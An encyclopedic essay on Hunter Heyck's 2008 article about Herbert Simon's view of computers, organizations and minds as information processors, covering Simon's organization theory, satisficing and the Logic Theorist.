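# Hunter Heyck's "Defining the Computer: Herbert Simon and the Bureaucratic Mind"

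## The 2008 article, its author and its thesis

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped found artificial intelligence, held that computers, organizations and human minds are all information processors, meaning systems that take in symbols, store and transform them, and act on the result. In *Defining the Computer*, the historian Hunter Heyck (2008) set out to explain how Simon arrived at this view and what he hoped to gain from it. The article's subtitle, "Herbert Simon and the Bureaucratic Mind", suggests the answer, since Simon had studied bureaucracies for well over a decade before he worked on his first computer program.

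Simon (1916–2001) earned his doctorate in political science at the University of Chicago in 1943. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later Carnegie Mellon University) from 1949, first in its business school and from 1965 as a professor of computer science and psychology. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in elementary logic.

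Writers often explain the range of Simon's work by saying that he was doing one thing all along. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, sees a single project running through the whole career and notes that Simon confessed to "monomania". *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of AI in those fields, likewise traces many of his ideas to the way organizations make decisions. Heyck's thesis is an explanation of the same kind, but it is more specific because it concerns how Simon classified things.

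The article appeared in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, volume 30, number 2 (April–June 2008). Part 1 (pages 42–51) covers Simon's work before he came to computing, and Part 2 (pages 52–63) covers his computer science of the 1950s, including cognitive science and AI. According to the bibliography dblp, the same issue included a technical history of internet email and a history of Netlib, a scientific-computing community, so Heyck was presenting a theory of offices to readers who were mostly interested in machines and code. The keywords for both parts include organization theory, operations research (the mathematical planning of military and business operations) and cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things). The discussion below takes the thesis from Heyck's two abstracts, and the evidence for and against it from Simon's own texts, Heyck's other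 work and other historians, not from the body of the article.

### What Heyck claims

In Heyck's central phrase, Simon understood the computer, the organization and the individual mind as "species of the genus information processor." This puts all three in one category, which is a stronger claim than comparing them. House cats and lions are both cats, so whatever is true of all cats is true of both. If a city budget office and a chess player are both information processors, then a sound theory of information processing has to fit both. Such a theory describes how each handles information and leaves out the office's paper and the player's neurons. The office receives requests, files them, processes them according to its rules and issues an allocation. The player takes in a position, recalls similar ones, works through some continuations and moves.

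The familiar story of early AI includes only two members of this class, the human mind and the computer. In the Encyclopedia.com entry *Computer Science*, for example, Simon and Newell start from the belief that all thought is symbol manipulation and conclude that the computer might work just as the human mind does. Heyck adds the organization as an equal third member. This addition is much of what makes the thesis interesting, because Simon knew organizations first.

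In Heyck's account, these three very different things belonged together for Simon because he saw them as "essentially, both organisms and bureaucracies." An organism, in this sense, is a system that maintains itself by adapting its behaviour to its environment. A bureaucracy is an organization that works through hierarchy, divided tasks and set procedures, and the word does not imply red tape here. The article's title mentions only the bureaucracy half of this claim.

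The claim comes to six statements, because each of the three things has to be both an organism and a bureaucracy. Two need almost no argument, since a large organization is a bureaucracy more or less by definition and a mind belongs to a living creature. It is also fairly easy to see an organization as an organism, because firms and agencies survive by adjusting to their surroundings. A computer resembles a bureaucracy in that a program hands tasks down to subroutines, parts of the program that each do one job when another part calls them. The mind is harder to accept as a bureaucracy, because thinking would have to consist of routines arranged in levels, with some directing others.

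The claim that the computer is an organism is even harder to accept. A machine of 1955 needed engineers to keep it running. If anything in it adapted, it was a program that changed course depending on what it found in the problem. So the claim is plausible only if "computer" means a machine running that kind of program, not the hardware alone.

The two halves are also in tension, because in ordinary speech a bureaucracy is rigid and an organism is flexible. A system that is both would cope with a changing world through routine, which is an odd idea if one thinks of routine as what people fall back on when they have stopped coping. One would have to check Simon's own texts to learn whether he held this idea, and whether he held both halves with equal conviction.

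Heyck's remaining claim is that Simon defined the computer in this way because he hoped to answer "the problems of choice and control in complex systems." The problem of choice is how someone with incomplete knowledge decides what to do. The problem of control is how to coordinate the separate choices of many people, as in a firm or a city government. The two appear to compete, since the more an employee's superiors settle in advance, the less the employee has left to decide. A computer program can combine them. It chooses in the sense that it takes one branch or another depending on the result of a test, but the programmer has set the test in advance. A clerk who applies a rule to a new case chooses in much the same way.

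These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single published passage in which Simon puts the three things in one genus is enough to confirm that he did so. Confirming his reason requires passages where he cites adaptation and hierarchy as what they have in common. His motive is the hardest to establish, because a definition can serve a purpose its author did not have in mind when adopting it. Even if Simon believed everything Heyck attributes to him, he could have taken the idea from computers and then applied it to organizations, rather than the other way round.

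### Why the definition of a computer has a history

Heyck asks what one influential person, Herbert Simon, took the computer to be, when he came to think so, and why. Philosophers still disagree about what a computer is, but Heyck's question can have an answer even if they never agree. Rapaport (2018) surveys a series of proposed definitions, including Simon's, and finishes by asking whether the brain and the universe are computers. In one of the survey's epigraphs, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski ask why people call a slide rule a computer but not an egg beater.

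The question was also open at the time, because the word "computer" had only just changed its meaning. Computers were originally clerks who calculated by fixed methods, and business, government and research establishments employed many thousands of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. A "computing machine" was a machine that did such a clerk's work, and plain "computer" replaced the phrase only in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The word was therefore linked to office work before Simon took it up. This supports Heyck's thesis less than it might seem to, because the human computer was a single worker carrying out instructions, whereas Simon compared the machine to the whole organization, including the people who set the goals and divided up the work.

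In the early 1950s people could see the same computer in at least three ways. Most customers wanted a calculator for firing tables, census returns or payrolls. Others saw a model of the brain. In 1945 John von Neumann, the mathematician who wrote the best-known early design for a stored-program computer, had likened its switching elements to neurons. People could also see the computer as a processor of symbols, in which a stored pattern might stand for a number, a word, a chess move or a line of a logical proof.

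A computer's circuits don't settle whether it should be defined as a calculator, a model brain or a processor of symbols, but the choice affected what people could learn from it. A student of organizations could get little from a calculator beyond faster arithmetic. Someone who saw the computer as a model brain would study its circuits and ask whether real neurons work like them. Someone who saw it as a processor of symbols would be more interested in the program, and could ask whether a person or an agency follows a similar one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how much opinion had to change before this last view seemed natural. People had come to regard computation as mindless work, and then came to regard cognition itself as computation. Heyck's thesis is about how Simon, one of the people most responsible for that second change, came to see cognition this way.

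### The biography and Heyck's later work

Before the article, Heyck wrote a book on Simon, *Herbert A. Simon: The Bounds of Reason in Modern America*, which Johns Hopkins University Press published in 2005 under the name Hunter Crowther-Heyck. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, also lists two 2006 articles under that name, one on Simon's business school at Carnegie and one on the patrons of postwar behavioural science. Publications from 2008 onward use the name Hunter Heyck.

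The biography is already organized around choice and control, the two terms of the 2008 abstract. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by the book distributor Woodslane, Simon created a "systems science" that joined two separate approaches to human behaviour, the sciences of choice and the sciences of control. Jeff Gibbens (2007), in *Book Review, LIS 810 (Uncovering Information Labor)*, a student's review for a library-studies course, writes that the book grew out of a Johns Hopkins dissertation called *Herbert Simon, organization man* and follows Simon's life up to the late 1960s. By his account, it begins in earnest with political science at Chicago in the 1930s, where "control" meant enlightened public administration within a representative government, and then covers the effort there to make social research mathematical.

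According to Gibbens, reviewers in four journals were friendly. They valued Heyck's account of the schools and institutions in which Simon worked, but wanted more about Simon as a person and were impatient that Heyck would not say whether Simon's lifelong faith in planning and modelling was justified. Coursework is a weak source for a book's reception, but the last complaint is plausible because Heyck also withholds judgment in the 2008 article. He explains there how Simon came to think of minds and offices as one kind of thing, but leaves open whether they are. Heyck was not an uncritical admirer of Simon. By Gibbens's account, he admits in the book's conclusion that he began sympathetic to Simon's economics but critical of his psychology and political science, and that he warmed to Simon as he learned more about his politics.

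Other scholars read the biography as a contribution to the history of cybernetics. Cohen-Cole (2007), in *Cybernetics and the machinery of rationality*, reviewed it together with a biography of Norbert Wiener, who founded the field, and Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams*, a history of how economics became what Mirowski calls a "cyborg science". This grouping matters for the thesis because historians who begin from cybernetics tend to look for the source of Simon's ideas in wartime machines and military research, whereas Heyck begins with city government.

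Spender disagrees more pointedly about economics. Frank Knight was the leading figure in Chicago economics when Simon was a student there, but the biography, as Spender observes, does not count him as an influence. Spender thinks he was one, in a "backhanded" way. Knight held that some economic behaviour lies beyond the reach of rigorous science, and Spender reads much of Simon's career as a reaction against that view, whether or not Simon was aware of it. If so, the dispute over how far science can go would explain part of the information processor's appeal, and public administration would explain less of it.

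The evidence is thin, however, and Spender calls the chapter speculative. Simon read Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* for his doctorate and cited it in four cursory footnotes to *Administrative Behavior*, his first major book on organizations. Simon does not mention Knight in his autobiography, and Spender found no sign of personal contact between them. An influence that consists of reacting against someone's ideas and leaves few citations is very hard to establish or rule out, and Heyck's decision to leave Knight out looks reasonable given this evidence.

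Heyck later extended the idea from Simon to a whole generation. *Age of System* (2015) is a history of American social science after the Second World War that draws on a survey of more than 1,800 journal articles, according to BookCurl's *Age of System*. Its main concept is the "bureaucratic worldview", a phrase Gibbens had already used in 2007 to describe Heyck's research. Dennis Bryson, in *System and Interdisciplinarity in Historical Perspective*, explains it as a way of seeing societies, organisms and cybernetic devices as complex, hierarchical systems with purposeful, adaptive behaviour. This description includes both parts of the 2008 claim, hierarchy as the mark of the bureaucracy and adaptation as the mark of the organism. Simon is one of many figures in the book, along with the sociologist Talcott Parsons, the economist Paul Samuelson, the psychologist George Miller and Wiener.

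This wider story helps the thesis about Simon by making it more believable that a scholar of the 1950s would see an office, an animal and a machine as the same sort of system, since so many others did. But it also weakens the thesis, because Samuelson and Wiener had not come up through public administration. If they reached a similar outlook without that background, Simon's years of studying city governments cannot fully explain his.

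Heyck has a reply to this in his 2014 *Isis* essay, *The Organizational Revolution and the Human Sciences*. He argues that between roughly 1920 and 1970, researchers in the human sciences came to treat every subject as a system defined by its structure, whatever its components were made of. He links the change to the "Organizational Revolution" in American society, which gave scholars new problems, new patrons and new control technologies that served as "tools to think with". On that account, scholars could absorb the outlook without working in a city manager's office. Heyck also describes influence as running in several directions between technologies, organizations and social science, which is probably accurate but makes it harder to say that any one idea passed from the office to the computer.

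The essay's main examples include Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, but not Simon. Simon built his own theory of organizations partly from Barnard's book *The Functions of the Executive*.

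## Simon's theory of organizations before he used computers, 1935–1955

Simon's theory of organizations grew out of a field study of playgrounds. In 1934–5 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department managed together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, and neither seemed to want the other's territory. Yet they argued constantly about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and paying people to supervise play. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled wondering why they did not do what his economics books suggested.

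The books advised balancing the two activities at the margin. If an extra dollar did more good in supervision than in maintenance, managers should shift money to supervision until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Someone who maximizes utility, meaning total benefit measured on a single scale, would divide a budget this way. The two managers couldn't, because nobody could measure how much benefit either activity produced, and their rough ideas of that benefit didn't match. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play together with adult help. Each judged the budget by a smaller goal whose progress he could observe, which Simon called subgoal identification.

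Simon told this story in a lecture more than forty years later, after two decades of work on computers and psychology. In it he links subgoal identification to what psychologists call problem representation, the way a person organizes a mass of information into a workable problem. The lecture is therefore better evidence of what puzzled him in 1935 than of any likeness he saw then between agencies and minds. A 1958 study by Simon and DeWitt Dearborn did support the observation itself. When executives read a business-school case about one company, those in sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those in manufacturing saw a problem of internal organization.

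### Decisions and their premises

Textbooks of the time offered administrators a set of principles. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) objected that these come in contradictory pairs, as proverbs do, and that the theory gave no basis for choosing between them. One principle was that only a few subordinates should report to each manager. An equally plausible one was that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. An agency with 64 front-line workers needs three levels of managers if each manager has four subordinates, but only two if each has eight, so giving each manager fewer subordinates adds a level.

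Simon wanted to start from a description of which decisions each person in an organization makes and what influences those decisions. An organization chart shows that a department has three bureaus, but it doesn't show who decides what. The article became a chapter of *Administrative Behavior*, which Simon published in 1947. He kept the book's original text intact through the fourth edition in 1997. The book takes the decision as its basic unit. On this view, managers get things done by influencing the decisions of the people at the bottom of the hierarchy. For example, a major doesn't fire a machine gun, but he is likely to affect a battle more than any single gunner because he decides the gunner's position and objective.

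Simon used the word "decision" for any process that narrows the possible actions down to the one a person carries out, including the reflex by which a typist's finger hits the right key. This matters for Heyck's thesis because a definition that does not require conscious thought could also apply to a machine. Simon's examples at that point were typists, engineers and soldiers.

A decision rests on premises, the facts and values that a person takes as given. Evidence can show that a factual premise, a claim about how the world works, is wrong, but evidence alone cannot settle a value premise, which concerns what is worth achieving. According to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, decisions made by people in high positions rest more on values, and those made lower down rest more on facts. The levels connect because a goal at one level is a means to a goal at the level above.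 In Simon's example, a typist moves their fingers to type, types to produce a letter, and produces the letter to answer an inquiry.

In the 1946 article, Simon also explains why premises matter so much. Two people with the same skills, values and knowledge, he wrote, "can rationally decide only upon the same course of action." If so, one can predict a rational official's decision by studying what goes into it and largely ignoring who the official is. This comes close to treating the official as an information processor, ten years before the Logic Theorist. It is some of the best early evidence for Heyck's thesis, although Simon's claim covers only rational decisions. He went on to list what limits rationality in practice: skills, habits and reflexes that are no longer conscious, loyalties that may conflict with the organization's aims, and gaps in knowledge.

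The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, lists five ways Simon thought organizations influence their members. Organizations divide up the work, so that each member faces only a few questions. They settle recurring questions in advance through standard practices, and they pass decisions down the hierarchy through authority. They communicate information in all directions. They also train members, teaching them premises for their decisions beforehand so that nobody has to send them each time.

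Simon took his account of authority from Barnard. A subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide him, whatever he thinks of its merits. A fireman's officers, for example, decide whether he uses a hose or an extinguisher. But people obey only orders that fall within a certain range, which Barnard called the "zone of indifference" and Simon called the "zone of acceptance." A secretary has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so she types whichever one her employer hands her. In a 1951 paper, Simon used this fact to explain why firms hire employees instead of buying each task separately. The employer doesn't yet know which letters he will need, and the secretary's willingness to type any of them lets him postpone that choice cheaply.

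In this scheme, a person can be under more than one authority. An official who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions is under that department's authority in that matter, whoever his boss is. Simon thought that strict unity of command, with one superior for each person, had never existed in any organization. The bureaucracy he had in mind was therefore looser than a single chain of command, since one decision could draw on premises from several specialists.

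Members also identify with their organization, meaning they judge options by the consequences for their own group. This greatly reduces the need for supervision, but loyalty to a bureau can harm the department it belongs to. In a 1988 interview, Simon credited Barnard with the ideas of authority and the zone of acceptance, and named identification, decision premises and the limits of rationality as his own main additions.

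### A recreation budget

In an invented example, a city council votes $60,000 for summer recreation and tells the department to put children in crowded districts first. Both decisions become premises for everyone below the council, and the priority is a value premise. The department head sets aside $20,000 for upkeep, roughly last year's share, which leaves $40,000 for play leaders. The personnel office reports that a leader costs $500 for the season, so the city can hire 80. A standing rule requires one leader for every 40 children. The head expects 160 children at each playground, so he or she assigns four leaders to each and opens 20 playgrounds in the most crowded districts. A playground supervisor takes all this as given and decides which leader runs which game on a rainy day.

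Nobody solved the whole problem, which would have meant comparing every possible use of the $60,000. The council didn't know what a play leader cost, and the supervisor never asked whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The head didn't work out whether the last dollar spent on mowing was worth as much as the last dollar spent on supervision, a calculation the managers in Milwaukee had been unable to make. He had the authority to set the split, so he could end the argument without showing who was right.

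The arrangement can adjust to attendance. If 240 children turn up at one playground, its supervisor reports the number and the head can send two more leaders from a quieter playground. It can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If a leader can really look after only 25 children, fewer than assumed, the error passes into every later decision even though each person does his job correctly.

### Settling for good enough

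In 1946 Simon still accepted maximization. He wrote that an administrator should choose, among options with the same cost, the one that accomplishes the most, and he placed this "administrative man" beside the "economic man" of the textbooks. *Administrative Behavior* said more about how people fall short of this ideal but, as Simon later admitted, it described their rationality mainly by what it lacked. He had yet to provide a mechanism for bounded rationality, which is choice that aims at goals but is limited by knowledge, attention and ability to calculate. He supplied one in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he proposed a drastic revision of economic man and "his brother" administrative man.

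The model starts with the usual elements of decision theory, which are a set A of possible actions, a set S of possible outcomes, and a value V(s) for each outcome s. Each action a can lead to any outcome in a subset of S, called Sₐ. In the textbook version, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome in Sₐ by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. This requires a value and a probability for every outcome. Simon let V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His decision-maker identifies a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S′. When he examines actions one at a time, he takes the first that passes and ignores the rest. Simon soon named this satisficing.

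The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, an idea from psychology. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose one offer arrives each week, and the seller must accept or refuse it before seeing the next. The table compares a seller who holds to $15,000 with one who starts at $17,000 and comes down by $500 a week.

| Week | Offer | Fixed level | Falling level |
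|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,500 | $15,000: refuses | $17,000: refuses |
| 2 | $14,200 | $15,000: refuses | $16,500: refuses |
| 3 | $15,400 | $15,000: sells | $16,000: refuses |
| 4 | $17,000 | already sold | $15,500: sells |

The seller with the fixed level gets $15,400 and never learns of the fourth offer. The other seller gets $1,600 more, but only by luck, since the fourth offer might have been $14,000. Simon expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. A falling level also makes the search likely to end.

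Simon shows in an appendix how the seller could calculate the best acceptance price, the lowest offer he should take on a given day. It equals the price he can expect if he refuses today and chooses well from then on, so he works backward from the last day. Suppose he has three weeks, must take whatever comes in the third, and is equally likely to be offered $13,000, $15,000 or $17,000 each week. Waiting for the last week is worth $15,000 on average, so in week two he should refuse anything less. Reaching week two is then worth ($17,000 + $15,000 + $15,000) / 3, or about $15,667, so in week one he should accept only $17,000. The arithmetic is easy, but the seller has to know the odds of every offer in every later week. Simon thought real sellers start high, watch the offers and adjust.

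Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. Two positions are a tiny sample, but the method is specific enough to write as a program.

Simon also considered choices that involve several goals. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much of one is worth how much of another. He can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets them all. The same mathematics covers a group whose members want different things, with one minimum per member. A Milwaukee budget would be acceptable if the grounds met one standard and the supervision met another, without anyone having to decide how much upkeep was worth how much supervision.

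This is good evidence that Simon put individuals and organizations in one class, because he gave them the same formal model. It is weaker evidence that he got the idea from organizations alone. He developed the 1955 paper from discussions in the summer of 1952 and drafted it as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its conclusion suggests uses for the model in designing computers. The 1946 article is the safer guide to what he thought before he was thinking about computers.

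### Feedback and the organism

In the 1955 paper, Simon usually calls the chooser an "organism", and the summary of his 1953 draft describes a model of choice by organisms "of limited computational ability". He was already interested in animals in 1945, when he circulated a preliminary version of *Administrative Behavior* that included a comparison of rats and humans in organizations. He cut the comparison before publication.

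Simon also took ideas about adaptation from engineering. A servomechanism compares the actual state of something with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, Simon (1952) treated a factory's rate of production as a control problem of this kind. He constructed a cost criterion for comparing decision rules and used the engineers' mathematics to study whether a system settles down. RAND's version is subtitled "A Study in the Theory of Organization".

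A simplified case shows why stability matters. A factory sells 100 units a week, and its stock is 40 units below target. Each week the manager makes 100 units plus some multiple k of the shortfall. If k is 0.5, the shortfall halves each week. If k is 2.5, the factory makes 200 units in the first week, which turns the shortfall of 40 into a surplus of 60. The manager then makes nothing the next week, sales of 100 units bring back the shortfall of 40, and the cycle repeats. A clerk could apply either rule without understanding it, yet the rule with k at 0.5 keeps the factory adjusted to its market, so a set procedure can also be a way of adapting. Of Simon's early examples, this one comes closest to being both a bureaucracy and an organism.

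In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon modeled a much simpler creature. It wanders along branching paths looking for food, can see only a few moves ahead, and heads for any food it sees. Let p be the share of points that hold food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead it can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings d^v new points into view. The creature must spot food within H − v moves, because it needs up to v moves to reach it. Its chance of starving is therefore (1 − p)^N, where N = (H − v) × d^v.

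If one point in 10,000 holds food, ten paths leave each point, and the creature sees three moves ahead, it looks at 100,000 points in the 100 moves it has to spot a meal. Its chance of starving is then below one in 10,000. A creature that wandered at random without seeing ahead would visit only 100 points and find food about one time in a hundred. A little foresight is enough here because of how the food and paths are laid out. When the creature also needs water, it can meet one need and postpone the other while its reserves last, so it never has to work out how much food a drink is worth. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski stresses this role of the surroundings and notes that Simon acknowledged the creature's similarity to the robots built by Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics.

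The two halves of Heyck's formula come mostly from different works by Simon. *Administrative Behavior* discusses offices, ranks and divided tasks at length but says much less about adaptation. The creature in Simon's 1956 paper is plainly an organism, but it has none of these administrative features. Simon briefly combines the two halves in his 1955 paper, where he writes that an organism may have "a whole hierarchy of rational mechanisms", with one process choosing an option and another adjusting the aspiration level. This hierarchy is inside a single chooser and is very different from a city department's.

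### Are Simon's organizations too rational?

Little thinks Simon gave organizations too much credit. He finds it surprising that the theorist of limited individual rationality was so confident about collective decisions, and points to failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Simon describes executives breaking general goals down into tasks for their subordinates, and takes for granted that the results will fit together. Little thinks this leaves out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. For example, Simon says the planning procedure for designing a battleship drew on every kind of expertise without difficulties over lines of authority. Little contrasts this with the experience of the British physicist Patrick Blackett in the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann interfered with Blackett's efforts to apply operations research to anti-submarine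 warfare.

The criticism is fair but needs some qualification. Simon began with a quarrel between two agencies, and he warned in 1946 that officials loyal to their own bureau may harm the larger organization. But he measured rationality by the larger organization's objectives, so he had to count such conflicts as limits on rationality. His approach therefore does little to explain how people fight over the objectives themselves. In 1997 Simon called the book "generally upbeat about organizations" and said it concentrates on the conditions that let them work well. The essay *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* (2007) adds that he set aside habit and emotion, which had been central for the American pragmatists before the war. Simon does include habit in his typist example and his list of limits, but he gives emotion much less attention.

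These faults matter less if the bureaucracy is a model of the mind. Such a model has to show how limited parts, each working from premises that other parts supply, could together produce sensible behaviour. Subroutines have no budgets, so the model can ignore the possibility that a bureau will hide bad news to protect its own. Simon could therefore base his model on an idealized office even if no city had one. But he could not use the success of real organizations as evidence that minds work the same way. And if motives such as fear and ambition conflict within a mind, a model that leaves out conflict will describe the mind badly too. Simon would have to watch people solving problems to find out whether they think like this.

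## From organizations to programs, 1952–1962

In 1952 Simon became a consultant to a RAND Corporation laboratory where researchers could follow how a crew handled information. RAND had built a full-scale replica of an Air Force early-warning station to study the crew as an organization. Crew members watched for aircraft on radar displays and decided when to send planes to investigate. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), researchers taped the crew's phone calls and looked for patterns in how members interacted and made decisions.

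Simon met Allen Newell there. Newell had left graduate study in mathematics for RAND, where he co-wrote two formal papers on organization theory before he lost faith in axioms as a guide to real agencies. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell*, a memoir, that they found common ground within minutes because both wanted to explain decisions in organizations by studying how people process information. The partnership behind the Logic Theorist began between two students of organizations, which fits Heyck's thesis well.

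The laboratory also changed Simon's idea of what a computer could do, though more or less by accident and not through any theory of organizations. RAND had no equipment for simulating the moving blips on a radar screen, so Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a card-programmed calculator work out where each plane would be and print the result as a map. The marks on the paper stood for aircraft, and Simon credited these maps with showing him that computers could do more than arithmetic.

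Simon moved toward programming gradually. In 1952 he sketched a chess program, and in the summer of 1954 he learned to program the IBM 701. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he began later that summer to think of people and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Newell also discussed simulating human problem solving that summer, during a long drive to watch Air Force exercises, but neither yet gave up his research on organizations. Newell turned from studying organizations to studying the mind in the autumn, after hearing Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratories describe a program that learned to recognize letters.

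Newell moved to Pittsburgh early in 1955 to work with Simon and take a doctorate in industrial management. They had planned to study organizations but worked on a chess program instead. Newell's design used aspiration levels to end a search and accepted moves that were "good enough", much like the house seller in Simon's paper of the same year. Newell never completed the program, but he, Shaw and Simon used some of its design in a later one.

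Carnegie Tech's first computer, an IBM 650, arrived in August 1956 in the basement of the business school, where Simon was associate dean. According to CMU Libraries' *At the Heart of the Work*, the school first used it to train business students in making complex decisions. Computing at Carnegie thus started among people who studied managers. But the Logic Theorist first ran on the JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer in California, so the location of the campus machine explains little about where the program's ideas came from.

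### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Newell, Shaw and Simon switched from chess to geometry and then to logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their program, the Logic Theorist, keeps a list of expressions it may take as true, which at first holds the book's five axioms and later includes theorems. To prove a new expression, it works backward from that expression toward something on the list.

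*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the program's methods. In substitution, the program looks for a listed expression that it can turn into the goal by replacing variables or by replacing a connective, such as "implies", with its definition. Detachment applies when the goal is B and the list contains "A implies B". A then becomes the new problem, because proving it would prove B. Chaining applies to goals of the form "a implies c". If the list contains "a implies b", the new problem is "b implies c". If it contains "b implies c", the new problem is "a implies b".

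Suppose the goal is "p implies p". Substitution fails because nothing on the list is similar enough. Detachment leads to the subproblem "prove p", which is hopeless because p could be any statement. Chaining finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)" and leaves the subproblem "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

An executive routine coordinates this work. It applies substitution first, then detachment, then the two kinds of chaining, and it selects the next subproblem. The methods share smaller routines, including one that tests whether two expressions are similar enough to be worth matching and one that makes them match.

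The program's first proof on a machine, on 9 August 1956, was of theorem 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". In words, if a statement implies its own denial, it is false. The proof needs only substitution and a definition:

1. The goal has one variable, with two places to the left of the main "implies" and one to the right. Only one of the five axioms has the same shape: "(A or A) implies A".
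2. The right-hand sides match if A is not-p. Putting not-p for A throughout gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". By that definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p".
4. Replacing the left-hand side accordingly gives "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which is the goal.

Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, got the same proof from a 1963 version of the program. In that version, rewriting an expression using a definition is a separate method, so the proof used one subproblem and two attempts at substitution.

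The program, running on the JOHNNIAC, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. About half of these took less than a minute each, and the slowest took up to 45 minutes. Newell and his colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search, their main alternative, would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems the program proved in minutes. The similarity test saved part of this time by leaving the program only about a tenth of the listed theorems to try in substitution.

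Without any change to the program, its results varied greatly with the contents of the list. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p", in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed. When the experimenters added theorem 2.03 to the axioms, it found a longer proof in fifteen minutes.

In a second *Executable Archaeology* paper, Moews and Shrager (2026) ran the original 1956 version of the Logic Theorist, probably for the first time on any machine. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, but only after Moews repaired several faults, including a substitution routine that could loop forever. The published design was therefore close to working, but less powerful than Newell and Simon expected in May 1956, when their trials by hand suggested that it would prove the chapter's theorems.

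### A program made of people

Simon had worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955. The next month he gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students and gave each a card describing one component of the program. Some acted as subroutines. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), the children also held up note cards that stood for the program's registers, which hold its current values. The group proved theorems, and Simon later called the scene "nature imitating art imitating nature."

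The trial with people and cards shows that the program did not depend on electronic hardware. This agrees with *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), where Newell and Simon were concerned with specifying the system and not with building it in a computer. The trial doesn't prove Heyck's thesis, because it doesn't show that they had modelled the program on an office. The group did work like a small office, in which each person followed a procedure and nobody needed to understand the whole proof, but people with cards could carry out a payroll program too. Newell and his colleagues wrote that a human can do anything a digital computer can, only more slowly.

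Newell and Simon based their next major program, the General Problem Solver, partly on a record of one person solving logic problems aloud. They studied the record in the summer of 1957, during a workshop on organizational behaviour at Carnegie Tech, and drew from it a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operation that usually reduces differences of that kind. It repeats these steps with no guarantee of success. The program could use this method in several fields if someone supplied the possible operations and specified which differences each one reduced.

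Means-ends analysis resembles the typist's chain of goals in *Administrative Behavior*, but Simon gives its immediate source as the record of one person's reasoning. The workshop on organizations was only the occasion for studying that record.

### The program and the office compared

The Logic Theorist and Simon's idealized office match at several points, but Simon did not draw all of these comparisons himself.

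| In the office | In the Logic Theorist | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at several levels | An executive routine, methods and smaller routines | Simon describes both as hierarchies, in different works |
| Division of labour | Each method tries one way of reaching a proof | A historian's inference |
| Decision premises | The goal and the listed theorems | A historian's inference |
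| Satisficing | The program stops at a proof or at a limit on effort | Simon notes the idea in Newell's chess design; extending it to this program is an inference |

The premises and theorems match quite closely. A method takes its goal from another part of the program and relies on the list without checking it, much as the playground supervisor relies on the budget. The experiments with theorem 2.12 also fit Simon's 1946 view that a rational official's decision depends on what goes into it. But any program needs inputs, so the likeness alone doesn't show that Simon had offices in mind.

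Satisficing is a more distinctive link. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace Simon's interest in heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, to his earlier work on bounded rationality. The 1956 version of the program stopped taking up new subproblems after more than 50 substitution attempts. It also didn't need to find the shortest proof, only a valid one. It still found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*, which delighted Russell.

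The 1958 paper contains both halves of Heyck's formula. Newell and his colleagues call the problem solver an "organism", and under the heading "Hierarchies of Processes" they describe two kinds of hierarchy in the program: the fixed arrangement of routines and the network of subproblems, which grows as the work goes on. As in Simon's factory model, a fixed procedure produces adaptive behaviour.

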